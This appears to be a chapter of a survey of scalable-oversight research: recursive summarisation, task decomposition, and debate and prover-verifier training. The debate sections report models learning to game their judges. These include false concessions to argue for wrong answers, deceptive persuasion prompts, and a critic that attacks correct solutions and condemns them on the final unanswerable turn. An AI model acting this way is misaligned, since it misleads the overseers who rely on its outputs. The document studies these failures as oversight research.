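In the first large experiment of this kind, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels far too long for the model to read at once (*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, 2021). A program cuts the book into passages of about 600 tokens. The model summarises each passage, then summarises groups of 10 to 13 of those summaries, and so on until one summary is left. An average book has about 200 passages and usually needs four layers of summaries. Because the program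 always makes the cuts, the model learned to answer subquestions and combine the answers, but not to choose the subquestions.

People supplied a separate training signal for each summary in the tree. They first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of the model's own summaries, and their choices trained a reward model for reinforcement learning. No reward passed from one summary to another, so a good final summary did not increase the reward for the passage summaries beneath it. Training on these small tasks saved a great deal of time, because reading and summarising a whole book took a person more than 13 hours, over 50 times as long as one small task.

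The labellers judged each summary only against the text the model was given, which above the lowest layer consisted of other summaries. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand for a dance. The model saw only that passage and summarised it as a marriage proposal. A higher summary that repeated the mistake would have counted as accurate. Wu and colleagues would have preferred labellers to use the lower summaries as an aid and consult the book when in doubt, an approach closer to amplification. They chose the simpler version partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time.

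Two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, but on average its summaries were much worse than those written by people. Ratings for whole books were lower than ratings for any of the separate steps, because mistakes and omissions from every layer end up in the final summary. If each of four layers kept an important detail 80% of the time, the detail would reach the final summary only 41% of the time. Some themes might be lost in the first layer. For example, a growing resentment between two characters may show only in small details, each too minor for a chapter summary.

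More training near the top of the tree didn't help. A model trained only on the opening part of each tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on whole trees was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues found that labellers agreed less when working from incoherent summaries, so the training signal was noisier higher up the tree. But the researchers had no good explanation for the decline and could not rule out a bug or chance. They also left out distillation, so no model learned to summarise a book in one step.

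Still, the people who gave the training signal had not read the books. Amplification is meant to replace judgements that would be too expensive to collect, and splitting up the task did that here.

### One model at every node

In *Recursive Agent Optimization*, Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) let the model choose how to split a task. Their agent writes and runs short Python programs, and one of its commands launches a fresh copy of the agent with a written goal. The copy returns a result and can launch copies of its own. The parent can run several copies in parallel or use one copy's result to write the next one's goal, and it combines the results in code. The calls form a tree with the same network at every node.

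#### How each call gets its reward

The reward for a node is

R = s + λ · (average s of its immediate children)

where s, between 0 and 1, measures how well the node did its own task, and λ sets the size of a bonus for delegating well. With λ = 0.4, a parent that succeeds after two of its three children succeeded gets 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. If the parent fails, it gets 0.27. A node that launches no copies gets only s.

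When Gandhi and colleagues based the bonus on the number of successful children instead of the average, the agent launched many copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Its success rate fell sharply after 40 training steps.

The program runs several trees on the same main task and calculates each call's advantage by subtracting the average root reward of the other trees from the call's own reward. Suppose there are four trees, λ is zero, and the roots score 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average for the second tree is then 2/3, so a child there that completed its subtask gets an advantage of +1/3 even though the tree failed, and a child that failed gets −2/3. Comparing children on identical subtasks would be less noisy, but the subtasks differ from tree to tree. The program also gives every depth of the tree the same total weight, because otherwise the many calls lower down could dominate training.

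#### Tasks and results

The baseline was a single agent trained by reinforcement learning without the ability to launch copies.

| Task | Check on the final answer | Check on subtasks | Single agent | Recursive agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft-Synth: craft an item whose ingredients may need crafting too | Program | Program | 73% | 96% |
| Oolong-Real: answer questions about very long game transcripts | Answer key, with partial credit | GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model | 0.20 | 0.32 |
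| DeepDive: answer questions that need a chain of web searches | Answer key | GPT-5-mini | 24% | 40% |

The crafting result is the strongest. Both agents trained only on problems of medium difficulty and had enough context to solve any problem without help. The recursive agent solved 88% of hard problems and the single agent solved 20%. When Gandhi and colleagues limited both to 8,000 tokens of context, the recursive agent still solved 88%, but the single agent solved none.

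Part of the recursive agent's gain on the transcripts comes from being able to read text longer than the context limit. Training allowed 32,000 tokens of context and the transcripts were at least 55,000 tokens long, so the single agent learned to search for keywords, while the recursive agent had copies of itself read the text in pieces. On the DeepDive test, the recursive agent answered 20 questions and the single agent answered 12. With only 50 questions, this difference could be due to chance.

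The comparison does not control for computation. On hard crafting problems that both agents solved, the recursive agent took 694 steps on average and the single agent took 252, though the recursive agent finished in less than half the time because its copies worked in parallel. The recursive agent also received more feedback in training, since a program or judge scored its subtasks. When every copy received the root agent's reward instead, the success rate on medium crafting problems after 100 training steps was 79% rather than 89%.

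### Learning where to split

A model rewarded for its helper's success may learn to split tasks in ways that suit the helper's quirks. In *Solver-Aware Decompositions for Programming-by-Example* (2026), one model proposes intermediate goals and a second, frozen model writes code to reach them. The first model earns more reward for goals that make the second more likely to write the correct code. When the researchers removed the supervised part of the objective, the first model collapsed into proposing degenerate goals that the second happened to tolerate. Only 2–9% of its splits on the training problems were right, and the two models solved fewer than 20% of the test tasks. This was a single run, but it suggests that reward alone may not teach a model to split tasks sensibly.

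In *DecompRL*, Decugis, Gloeckle and colleagues (2026) trained models to write programs in separate parts. One copy of the model splits a programming problem into as many as six functions, and another writes eight versions of each function without seeing the code for the other functions. Combining the versions in every possible way gives up to 8⁶, or 262,144, programs from 49 calls to the model. Both copies learn from whether the combined programs pass hidden tests.

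On 279 problems from LiveCodeBench, this method solved 25% with a budget of 10,000 tokens per problem, compared with 32% for ordinary reinforcement learning. With 500,000 tokens per problem, it solved 48%, compared with 44%. The method helps only when there are many combinations to try, and it needs the tests to pick out the ones that work.

A model can learn a way of splitting up tasks that also works on new problems. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, trained only the top-level calls of a system that hands pieces of a long text to helper calls. After training on short tasks, the system also improved on versions 2 to 64 times longer. Training it to find essays with similar writing styles also helped it find similar mathematics problems. The top-level model could reuse its way of dividing the work, and each helper still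 received a short piece of a kind it could already handle. A developer might teach splitting on tasks with known answers and then use it on tasks without them, though the paper tested only tasks with known answers.

### What decides success

Recursive Agent Optimization and DecompRL judge a split by whether it leads to a final answer that passes a check from outside the tree. Their experiments show that a model can learn to decompose tasks. Amplification depends on the stronger claim that decomposition can itself supply the measure of success when no outside check exists. A transit plan, for example, has no hidden test that would reveal that a sensible-looking set of subquestions left out something important.

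The root's own answer was still scored against an answer key, so GPT-5-mini's scoring of subtasks that had none may not be a step towards the stronger claim. On the transcripts, where λ was 0.4, a root with a wrong answer could earn at most 0.4 from the judge's verdicts on its children, while a fully correct answer earned at least 1. On DeepDive, λ was zero, so the root's reward depended only on the answer key.

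In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced the outside judge of subtasks with the agent itself. Before an agent launches a copy of itself for a subtask, it writes a weighted list of success criteria, and the same model later scores the copy's work against the list. On TextWorld-Sync, a set of text games that require coordination, this method had a 51.1% success rate with no training in how to write criteria. Recursive Agent Optimization, which used an external judge for every subtask, had a 51.9% success rate. The game still checked the final outcome in both cases.

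Training the agent to write better criteria raised success to 60.3%, and adding a reward for useful delegation raised it to 65.1%. To train the criteria, Lyu and colleagues ran each subtask several times, had an outside judge mark each attempt as a success or failure, and rewarded lists of criteria that gave the successes higher scores. On the crafting task, they also tried adding a reward that needs no labels, for lists that spread the scores widely, but success fell from 74.8% to 65.8%. Spread doesn't measure whether the criteria are good, because a list that ranks every attempt in the wrong order spreads the scores just as widely as one that ranks them correctly.

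*Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks* (Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) has the model divide the reward for each attempt among named skills, but limits this self-grading by requiring the shares to add up to the reward from the environment. The model can credit the wrong skill, but it can't increase its total reward by doing so.

### Targets built from the model's own answers

*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a closer test of amplification because nobody checks the training targets for the harder problems during training. The model first trains on small problems with correct answers provided. It then answers the parts of larger problems, a fixed rule combines its answers, and the model trains to give the combined answer directly. This cycle repeats with larger problems. In the comparison condition, the model trains on its own one-step answers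 to the same problems.

One task was to write Bash pipelines, chains of commands for processing text. To output the first five lines of a file and then sort them in descending order, the model writes `head -5` for the first step and `sort -r` for the second, and a program joins them with a pipe symbol. In the first round, 91% of the training targets built this way were correct, compared with 8% of the model's one-step answers. After three rounds, average accuracy on pipelines of two to six commands rose from 5% to 88%, although training included no pipelines longer than four. Training on one-step answers never raised accuracy above 11% at any of these lengths.

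The starting model could already solve 95% of these pipelines if a program split them up at test time, so training had mostly taught it to do the same work in one step. Another task has questions of two to four steps, with splits written by people. A two-step example is "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" On four-step questions, training raised the largest model's score from 38% to 52% when it answered directly, which is higher than the 44% the starting model scored with the splits supplied. On two-step and three-step questions, the starting model with splits still did better than the trained model answering directly. The model improved even though only 65% of the training targets were right in the first round.

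#### Wrong answers and wrong rules

Shin and colleagues separate two causes of wrong targets. Let ε be the share of problems with at least one wrong subanswer, and ξ the share on which the rule would give a wrong result even if every subanswer were right. The share of wrong targets is at most ε + ξ. A better model lowers ε but does not change ξ.

In their addition task, the rule cuts each number into blocks, adds the blocks and writes the results side by side. For 1133 + 2244, it joins 33 and 77 into 3377, which is correct. For 1160 + 2245, it joins 33 and 105 into 33105 instead of carrying the 1 to get 3405. By the last round, about 83% of the targets were wrong, nearly all because of such missed carries. Average accuracy on numbers of 8 to 23 digits was 34%. Once the researchers discarded problems with a carry between blocks, it rose to 94%.

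The repair was possible because the researchers knew exactly when the rule would fail. But someone who asks separately about the cost of a new rail line and the cost of a new bus network may not realise that building both at once would drive up wages, so the total could be wrong even if every subanswer is right.

Correct targets can also leave out some kinds of cases. In a task to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string, the rule took the longer of the runs found in the string's two halves, so no target could contain a run longer than both. The trained model was 98% accurate overall but nearly always failed when a run crossed the join between the halves and was at least three symbols longer than any run in either half.

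#### A first success for trial and error

Decomposition can also help reinforcement learning get started. On puzzles that apply five operations to a string of letters, ordinary reinforcement learning never produced a correct attempt in 80 million tokens, so it had nothing to reinforce. Shin and colleagues trained the model briefly on combined targets, 77% of which were right, before starting reinforcement learning. This model reached 19% accuracy with half as many tokens. The targets only had to make some correct attempts likely, because the reward during reinforcement learning came from an answer key.

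In all these tasks, the splits came from outside the model. The Bash instructions list the steps in order, and people had annotated the questions to show how to split them. The experiments therefore test amplification with a mostly reliable splitter, as the 2018 puzzles did. Unlike the puzzles, they use natural language and a model that supplies its own subanswers from the start.

### Judging in pieces without an answer key

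Other researchers split up the judgement rather than the task. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, ask an evaluator model questions about an output, such as whether the answer is correct and whether the reasoning is consistent, and use the probability it assigns to a favourable answer as the reward. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of training on labels. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) splits the judgement further. A model writes criteria for an open-ended task and breaks a criterion into finer ones whenever more than two of the candidate responses meet it.

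*DecomposeRL* (2026) trains a model to check factual claims by asking subquestions. When a claim has no label, training uses the most common answer among the model's own attempts as the label and rewards the attempts that match it. This works if most attempts are right. If six of eight attempts make the same mistake, training reinforces those six and discourages the two correct ones.

These methods train on decomposed judgements without ground truth, but breaking a judgement into parts does not necessarily make the evaluator more capable. An evaluator that cannot tell whether a proof is valid may be no better at telling whether each step is valid. In amplification, by contrast, the evaluator could ask the improving model further questions, and the answers would let it judge harder work in the next round.

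### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would be a form of sandwiching. The overseer, either a person or a weaker model, could handle small questions but not the whole task, and would have to work out for itself how to split the task up. The model would train for several rounds on answers or scores built from its own subanswers, with no outside check on the harder questions. Researchers would use the answer key only at the end.

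The most informative comparison would be with a run in which the same overseer judges answers without splitting them up. If decomposition provides a better goal, the amplified run should score higher on the hidden key, and continue to do so as the questions get harder. Some tasks, such as addition with carries, should have an obvious but wrong way of splitting, to test whether the overseer notices. The test should also include a reinforcement learning version, to see whether accuracy on the hidden key falls while the overseer's scores rise.

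No published experiment appears to have met all these conditions. Wu and colleagues used human judges who hadn't read the books, but a program did the splitting and nobody distilled the result. Shin and colleagues ran the full cycle, but they used supplied splits and didn't test a version in which the overseer scores the model's answers. In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues still described breaking hard-to-judge tasks into easier ones as something an oversight protocol could do. A small version of the experiment looks feasible with the question-answering task that Shin and colleagues used. Answers to its harder questions already exist and aren't used in training, so researchers could withhold the annotated splits and have a weaker model write its own.

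## Training debaters on reading comprehension

Sampling shows which arguments a judge rewards, but finding out what a model learns from those rewards requires training it. At least three groups have trained language models to debate questions from QuALITY, a dataset of reading questions about long stories. Two of the groups trained models that won more debates. The third, Guan and Hou, saw almost no learning and blamed the scheme itself.

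### Anthropic's first runs

Anthropic wanted to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2, released in 2023, were good enough for research on debate. In its earlier attempts, debaters had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so in the new design each side gave a single speech. One copy of the model argued for the right answer and another for a wrong one, and neither saw the other's speech. As in other debates about QuALITY, the judge saw only the speeches and their checked quotations.

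Before training, the researchers tested whether best-of-N selection made debaters win more often. It did, and they took this as a sign that training on the same verdicts was worth trying.

The reward came from the judge's logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible outputs before converting them into probabilities. The debater for answer A received the logit for A minus the logit for B, and the debater for B received the negative of that. If p is the probability of A when the judge considers only the two answers, this difference equals

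log(p / (1 − p))

A judge who gives A an 80% chance therefore pays its debater 1.39 and charges the opponent 1.39. At 99%, the figure is 4.60.

At first Anthropic trained only the debaters, and they soon found a weakness in the judge. When arguing for a wrong answer, they conceded that the right one might look correct at first glance, then claimed that a closer look supported their own. The problem went away once Anthropic also trained the judge, by supervised learning, to predict the correct answer from the two speeches.

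This fix needs an answer key, which nobody would have for the questions debate is meant for. To address this, Anthropic proposed a follow-up in which researchers would train the judge on tasks with known answers, freeze it, and then train debaters on a new task, using that task's answer key only for scoring.

The researchers trained on 1,586 questions and tested on another 500. For comparison, they trained a "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers.

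| Training steps | Judge who reads the debate | Blind judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

The blind judge was right about two thirds of the time, so the more plausible answer is often the correct one. Training didn't improve the blind judge on new questions, but the advantage from reading the debate grew from 5.9 to 10.7 percentage points. This suggests that the judge that read the debates had learned something about assessing speeches.

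Most of that growth probably came from training the judge, since each figure averages over debaters of every strength. The debaters got better at winning, as measured by Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against one another. But judges were not noticeably more accurate when both debaters were stronger. When one debater was stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on which one argued for the right answer.

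Anthropic attributed the missing relation to the limits of its models. It concluded that the protocol showed promise in a simple, constrained setting and that Claude 2-level models were good enough to continue with. It thought the work most needed more tasks and more data. It did not test consultancy, so the results don't show whether the judge would have done as well with one adviser as with two opponents.

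### Learning from pairs of speeches

Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters while keeping the judge fixed. Their debater was a version of Meta's Llama 3 with eight billion weights. Each side wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's, then a second speech after reading both openings.

The judge was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo. Before fine-tuning, it agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, although consultants defended the right answer only half the time. Arnesen and colleagues therefore trained it to predict the verdicts and confidence levels of people who had judged earlier debates and consultancies. About 10% of those verdicts were wrong, but the training still made the judge more accurate and its probabilities much better calibrated.

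The debater first learned to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. It then trained by a modified form of direct preference optimisation, or DPO. This method takes two outputs for the same prompt and adjusts the model to favour the better one. According to the model in training, the probability that speech y₀ is better than speech y₁ is

P_model = σ( β [ log(π(y₀)/π_ref(y₀)) − log(π(y₁)/π_ref(y₁)) ] )

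Here π is the policy in training, π_ref is the policy before this stage, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The constant β, which was 0.5, controls how far the policy has to move to change the probability. Ordinary DPO pushes this probability towards 1 whenever y₀ wins, however narrow the win. Arnesen and colleagues instead set a target that depends on the margin:

P_target = σ( γ [ r₀ − r₁ ] )

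where r is the judge's average confidence in the debater's side after that speech, and γ was 7 for debate.

To estimate r, the program lets one debater branch. Suppose the debater is defending answer A and writes two openings, then two second speeches after each opening, making four complete debates. If the judge's confidence in A is 0.8 and 0.6 in the debates after the first opening, and 0.5 and 0.3 in those after the second, the openings score the averages, 0.7 and 0.4, and the debate yields three pairs.

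| Pair | Scores | Target probability for the better speech |
|---|---|---|
| The two openings | 0.7 and 0.4 | 0.89 |
| Second speeches after the first opening | 0.8 and 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Second speeches after the second opening | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.80 |

Training tries to make the model's probability match the target. For scores of 0.8 and 0.6, the ratio of the better speech's probability to the worse one's should grow by a factor of e^(7 × 0.2/0.5), or about 16. For scores of 0.55 and 0.50, the factor is only about 2. Ordinary DPO would keep increasing the ratio in both cases. The full method also includes a small term that directly raises the probability of the better speech.

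Using the margins helped. In a trial with one round of training, a model with logit-based rewards won 71% of its debates against a model trained with ordinary DPO, but only 42% against a model whose reward was the judge's confidence itself. A logit-based reward rises much more when the judge's confidence goes from 90% to 99% than when it goes from 50% to 59%, while the confidence reward rises equally in both cases.

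### Stronger debaters and more accurate verdicts

The final training data contained 15,024 pairs, half from each of two rounds of debates. Arnesen and colleagues then tested successive versions of the model on 433 new questions. The model that had only imitated speeches had a win rate of 31% against the other versions, while the fully trained model had a win rate of 67%. The judge was four percentage points more accurate when two copies of the final model debated each other (p < 10⁻⁶).

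Consultants became more persuasive too. The judge accepted their answer 36% of the time before this training and about 50% afterwards, but became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

To find out what made debate more accurate, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three kinds of consultancy. These are averages over all versions of the models:

| Setting | What the judge does | Accuracy |
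|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | Reads a consultant who argues for one assigned answer | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Assesses a consultant for each answer separately, and a program averages the results | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Reads the consultants for both answers together | 75% |
| Debate | Reads two debaters trained against each other | 77% |

Most of the nine-point gap between single consultancy and debate arises because the judge hears both sides and can compare them directly. The debaters' replies to each other seem to add little, since the judge was just as accurate when separately trained debaters gave one speech each with no chance to reply.

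The one-speech debates also isolate the effect of training. With one speech each, double consultancy and debate look the same to the judge and differ only in how the speakers were trained. In the second half of training, judges were more accurate with every version of the debater than with every version of the consultant, though the difference from the final consultant was not significant. Training against an opponent therefore seems to improve speeches even if nobody answers them. This is encouraging for debate as a training method, but Irving and colleagues had a different mechanism in mind, which depends on refuting lies.

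After this training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story than before, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer, although the consultant's figure is noisy. In the consultant's second speech, 98% of the quoted material repeated quotes from its first. An untrained GPT-4o judge ranked the debaters in almost the same order as the trained judge did (the correlation between win rates was 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they seem to have learned partly what persuaded one particular judge.

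Some of debate's gain may come from the longer quotations, since the judge couldn't read the story. The judge was also a more capable model than the debaters, and its only disadvantage was not having the story, so the experiment doesn't show that a weaker reasoner could supervise a stronger one.

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, found a similar relation without changing any weights. They evolved the prompts that told debaters how to argue. They kept the half that won most often and had a model write variations on them. In a run with a seven-billion-parameter model and ten questions, prompts with higher Elo ratings led to more accurate verdicts (r = 0.89).

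That correlation between skill and accuracy looks stronger than it otherwise would because Reedi and colleagues included a group of prompts that they deliberately kept inept at debating. In a run with 100 questions, prompts based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Winning debaters can thus make the judge more accurate on average while arguing deceptively.

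### Why assigned answers teach little about honest answering

In both training projects, the prompt told each debater which answer to defend. The two speeches in a DPO pair argue for the same answer, so the update can improve the model's case for that answer but doesn't train the model to choose it. Half of the pairs argue for the wrong answer, and in those the preferred speech is the one that misled the judge more. The rise in the judge's accuracy shows that training helped the right side more, but not that the model became more inclined to answer questions truthfully.

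Arnesen and colleagues once let a debater pick its own side, to sort the questions by difficulty. This debater, a model trained only to imitate speeches, chose the right answer 66% of the time. The judge later reached the right verdict in 82.5% of debates on the questions the model had answered correctly and 65.7% of debates on the others, or about 77% overall. The verdicts therefore contained information that the model's own choices did not.

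A developer could use this information to train the model to choose the answer that wins. Like the digit classifier trained on debate verdicts, the model could become more accurate than the judge if the judge's mistakes were random. If the judge always made the same mistake on the same question, a model that matched its verdicts exactly would be about 77% accurate. Neither project trained a model this way. Kenton and colleagues later let the proposer choose its own answer, which made it possible to measure whether debate improved the answers themselves.

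Assigning sides also depended on the answer key because, in every debate, the experimenters paired the right answer with the most tempting wrong one. If they had picked two of QuALITY's four options at random, both would have been wrong half the time, and the judge would have reinforced a wrong answer in those debates. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael described as underexplored the problem of how to choose between two wrong answers in a way that still moves the model in the right direction.

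### A prover that barely moved

In prover-estimator debate, the prover has to split a claim into useful subclaims and find the ones where the estimator's probabilities are wrong, which is more demanding than defending an assigned answer. Guan and Hou tried to train this behaviour in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, using a separate copy for each role.

A debate began with the claim that a certain option was the right answer to a question about a story. The estimator could read the story. When a debate reached a subclaim simple enough to check, commercial models from OpenAI and Google checked it several times, and the majority vote served as the truth. The training followed the leader-follower schedule that Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend:

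1. The program ran three debates for each claim in a batch.
2. The estimator trained on the resulting labels to lower its Brier score, (y − p)², where p is its probability for a subclaim and y is 1 if the subclaim is true and 0 if it is false.
3. After every fifth iteration, the prover trained by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for moving away from the original model.

In the main run, which had at most 100 iterations, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 0.6 and its Brier score fluctuated without a clear trend. The prover's average reward was mostly negative. Its KL divergence, a measure of how far its output probabilities had moved from those of the original model, stayed almost flat. Runs with models of three billion and eight billion weights lasted somewhat longer but had similar results, with the prover's reward near zero.

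A sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model shows how poor the arguments were. The first subclaim didn't represent the original claim, and the second wasn't directly related to the first. The estimator gave probabilities near 0.5 throughout.

Guan and Hou conclude that the agents "converge to degenerate strategies" and that incentives at equilibrium do not reliably lead to behaviour that gradient training can learn. They call the failures "structural rather than artifacts of scale or implementation fidelity", but they don't regard the result as a refutation of the theory.

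### Is the failure structural?

The flat KL divergence is the strongest evidence against this reading, because it means the prover hardly changed and so cannot have converged to anything through training. Guan and Hou write that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. The run is therefore informative about the original model and the weakness of the updates, but it provides very little evidence about where stronger training would lead.

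The prover also had few chances to learn, because 100 iterations with an update every fifth allow at most 20 rounds of prover updates. A single pass through the final data of Arnesen and colleagues, in batches of 32 pairs, takes about 470 updates. Few updates don't necessarily prevent learning, since Anthropic's debaters improved within 50 steps, but those debaters started from a far more capable model. The leader-follower schedule deliberately updates the prover less often, so a run that uses it has to last longer.

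#### What the rewards can show

A reward near zero doesn't necessarily mean failure in this game, because the theory guarantees an honest prover an average reward of only 1/ρ^(d+1). Here ρ measures how sensitive the argument is to doubts about its subclaims, and d is the number of levels. With ρ = 3 and two levels, the guaranteed average is 1/27, or about 0.037. If the reward in single debates has a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes about 730 debates for an average of 0.037 to be twice its standard error.

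A persistently negative reward is more informative, because a prover in the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues can always avoid one. If it says in every round that the estimator's probability is about right, it gets zero each time and keeps its small initial reward. A prover that earns less than this has missed an easy improvement and is not at an equilibrium. This applies to Guan and Hou's experiment only if its reward matches the one in the theory, and they describe the prover's reward in words without giving a formula.

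The labels were also noisy. If the models that check subclaims err at random in a fraction e of cases, the average difference in reward between a good move and a bad one is multiplied by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.2, the difference falls to 60% of its original size, and measuring it equally well takes about 2.8 times as many debates. Random errors only slow learning, but consistent ones could teach the prover the wrong strategy.

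#### What the subclaims can show

The theory guarantees a prover a positive reward only if the truth of each claim follows from the truth of its subclaims, so the guarantee doesn't apply when the subclaims have little to do with the claim. The other half of the theorem still applies, and under it a good enough estimator can keep the reward low for a prover with bad arguments. Low rewards for incoherent subclaims are therefore consistent with the theory. Incoherent subclaims also make the estimator hard to assess. If a subclaim is too vague to check, 0.5 may be a sensible answer. An accuracy of 0.6 could also come from always giving the same verdict, if 60% of the subclaims had the same label.

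#### Missing comparisons

Guan and Hou describe two baselines with the same budget, a model that answers directly and an ordinary debate between a prover and a challenger, but report no scores for either. The ordinary debate scores would have helped show whether the models learned nothing because of the training setup, with its few updates, or because of prover-estimator debate itself. The abstract also mentions an analysis of the models' internal representations, but the paper gives no results for it.

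The paper compares the estimator with an untrained one, but some of the untrained estimator's replies contained no valid probability. The program gave these replies a Brier score of zero, the best possible, which makes the untrained estimator look better than it was.

The larger models are the best evidence for a structural failure, because adding weights was not enough. But those runs had the same noisy labels, shallow debates and small number of prover updates. Arnesen and colleagues got an eight-billion-weight model to improve at ordinary debate on the same dataset. Their model had an easier task, imitated thousands of speeches first, and had a judge with well-calibrated probabilities. Any of these might explain the difference.

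The theory does not rule out a mismatch between the incentives and gradient training, and one may well exist, but this experiment could not have detected it. Guan and Hou list most of these weaknesses as limitations, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that scale and implementation do not explain the failure.

### How to interpret a run that learns nothing

If the problem was too little learning, cleaner labels, better subclaims or more updates should improve performance. If gradient training cannot teach the scheme, the prover should still fail even after each part has worked on its own. Guan and Hou propose a sequence of checks that could distinguish these explanations. The last column gives the most natural interpretation of a failure at each stage.

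| Stage | What should work before going on | What a failure would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Labels | The checking models agree on simple claims that a program can verify | The reward is too noisy |
| 2. Subclaims | The prover, with prompting but no training, writes subclaims that bear on the main claim | The starting model lacks the skill |
| 3. Estimator alone | Training on good subclaims gives accurate probabilities for new ones | The estimator is too weak or has too little data |
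| 4. Fixed estimator | The prover improves when its opponent doesn't change and its subclaims follow set forms | The prover's reward is too weak or its updates too few |
| 5. Joint training | Both improve together under a cautious schedule | The two learners disrupt each other |
| 6. Hidden flaws | The trained pair copes with long arguments designed to hide an error | Training has not produced the protection that the theory promises |

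Only a failure at stage 5, after success at the earlier stages, would be good evidence for the mismatch that Guan and Hou describe, but their experiment started at stage 5.

A failure at stage 4 would still be ambiguous, because the prover might have nothing to exploit or the training might be broken. An easy test case would help distinguish the two. For example, researchers could use an estimator that always answers 0.9 on a set of subclaims, half of which are false. A prover that always says "too high" would then gain 0.4 per round on average, before weighting. If the prover doesn't learn even this strategy, the problem is probably the learning rate, the number of updates or the penalty for moving.

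Kenton and colleagues used a similar method to find out why their critic stopped improving in mathematics debates. With the solutions kept fixed, the critic could learn to tell right ones from wrong ones, but it learned slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The difficulty was therefore in learning from a reward that depended on the judge.

In joint training, the reward can also stay flat while the players improve. Kenton and colleagues checked for this by testing players from one point in training against opponents from slightly earlier and later points. If a later prover does better than an earlier one against the same estimator, the prover is still learning. If it does no better and its KL divergence is flat, as in the run by Guan and Hou, it has probably learned nothing. If its outputs have changed a lot but its results against old opponents rise and fall,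 the players may be cycling through strategies without improving overall.

The most direct test of the structural claim would be to start the players close to the intended solution. Researchers could train the prover to imitate honest, coherent arguments, train the estimator until its probabilities are accurate, and then let both learn from the game. If the players keep playing honestly, the earlier problem was in reaching honest play. If several runs with different seeds all move away from honest play, as simultaneous updates move away from the equilibrium in the game f(x, y) = xy, then more training of the same kind would not help.

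Training time is another reason to run the early checks first. The eight-billion-weight run took four days to complete 120 iterations. At that speed, 470 prover updates, with one update every fifth iteration, would take about 78 days, whereas the first two stages need no training.

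## Training a proposer against a critic on mathematics

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write solutions to school mathematics problems that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check. The model was rewarded for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated. After several rounds, people working under time pressure also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. The scheme needs an answer key, both to reward the provers and to train the verifier. Two experiments from 2026 ran debate training without the answer key, using a frozen judge that reads a solution and a critique of it.

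### A better proposer and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model from Meta. They compared two forms of debate with training on the judge alone and with training on the answer key. In the shorter debate, the critic responded once to the proposer's solution. In the longer one, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic replied a final time. Each training step used eight debates on each of 64 problems. A run of 100 steps cost about $250, and they ran each version only once.

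The proposer became more accurate on held-out problems in every version. Both debate versions did better than training on the judge alone and worse than training on the answer key, as Wells and colleagues had hoped. The experiment used a single seed, so this order could be due to chance.

Meanwhile, after about 50 training steps in the longer debate, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, calling it incomplete or inadequate whether or not it was. In the longer debate, it also learned to agree with the solution at first and condemn it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. The same tactics took longer to mislead a stronger judge, which was a copy of the model used for the proposer and critic.

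Wells and colleagues mainly blame the rules of the game. The critic earns reward only when the judge rejects a solution, so it gains nothing by admitting that a solution is correct, and it always speaks last. They suggest penalising the critic when the proposer can show that an attack is spurious, or having both sides write their final statements at the same time. They do not know whether these changes would make the game robust or only expose subtler failures.

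#### Why the proposer kept improving

If the judge becomes stricter towards every solution, the proposer improves more slowly, but it keeps improving as long as the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones.

This reasoning assumes that the judge's mistakes have no pattern that the proposer can learn. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) studied what happens when they do. In 814 training runs, they taught models with seven or eight billion weights to answer factual questions from memory or abstain. If the judge rewarded a wrong answer, the model memorised it for that one question, but errors about a whole kind of question spread much further. One judge rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about the capitals of former states, and the model then abstained on 98% of new questions about such capitals. The loss did not show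 in the model's overall accuracy or its rate of abstaining.

A mathematics judge that accepted every objection to arguments by symmetry might likewise teach a proposer to avoid such arguments. Both mathematics experiments measure overall accuracy, which could hide this effect.

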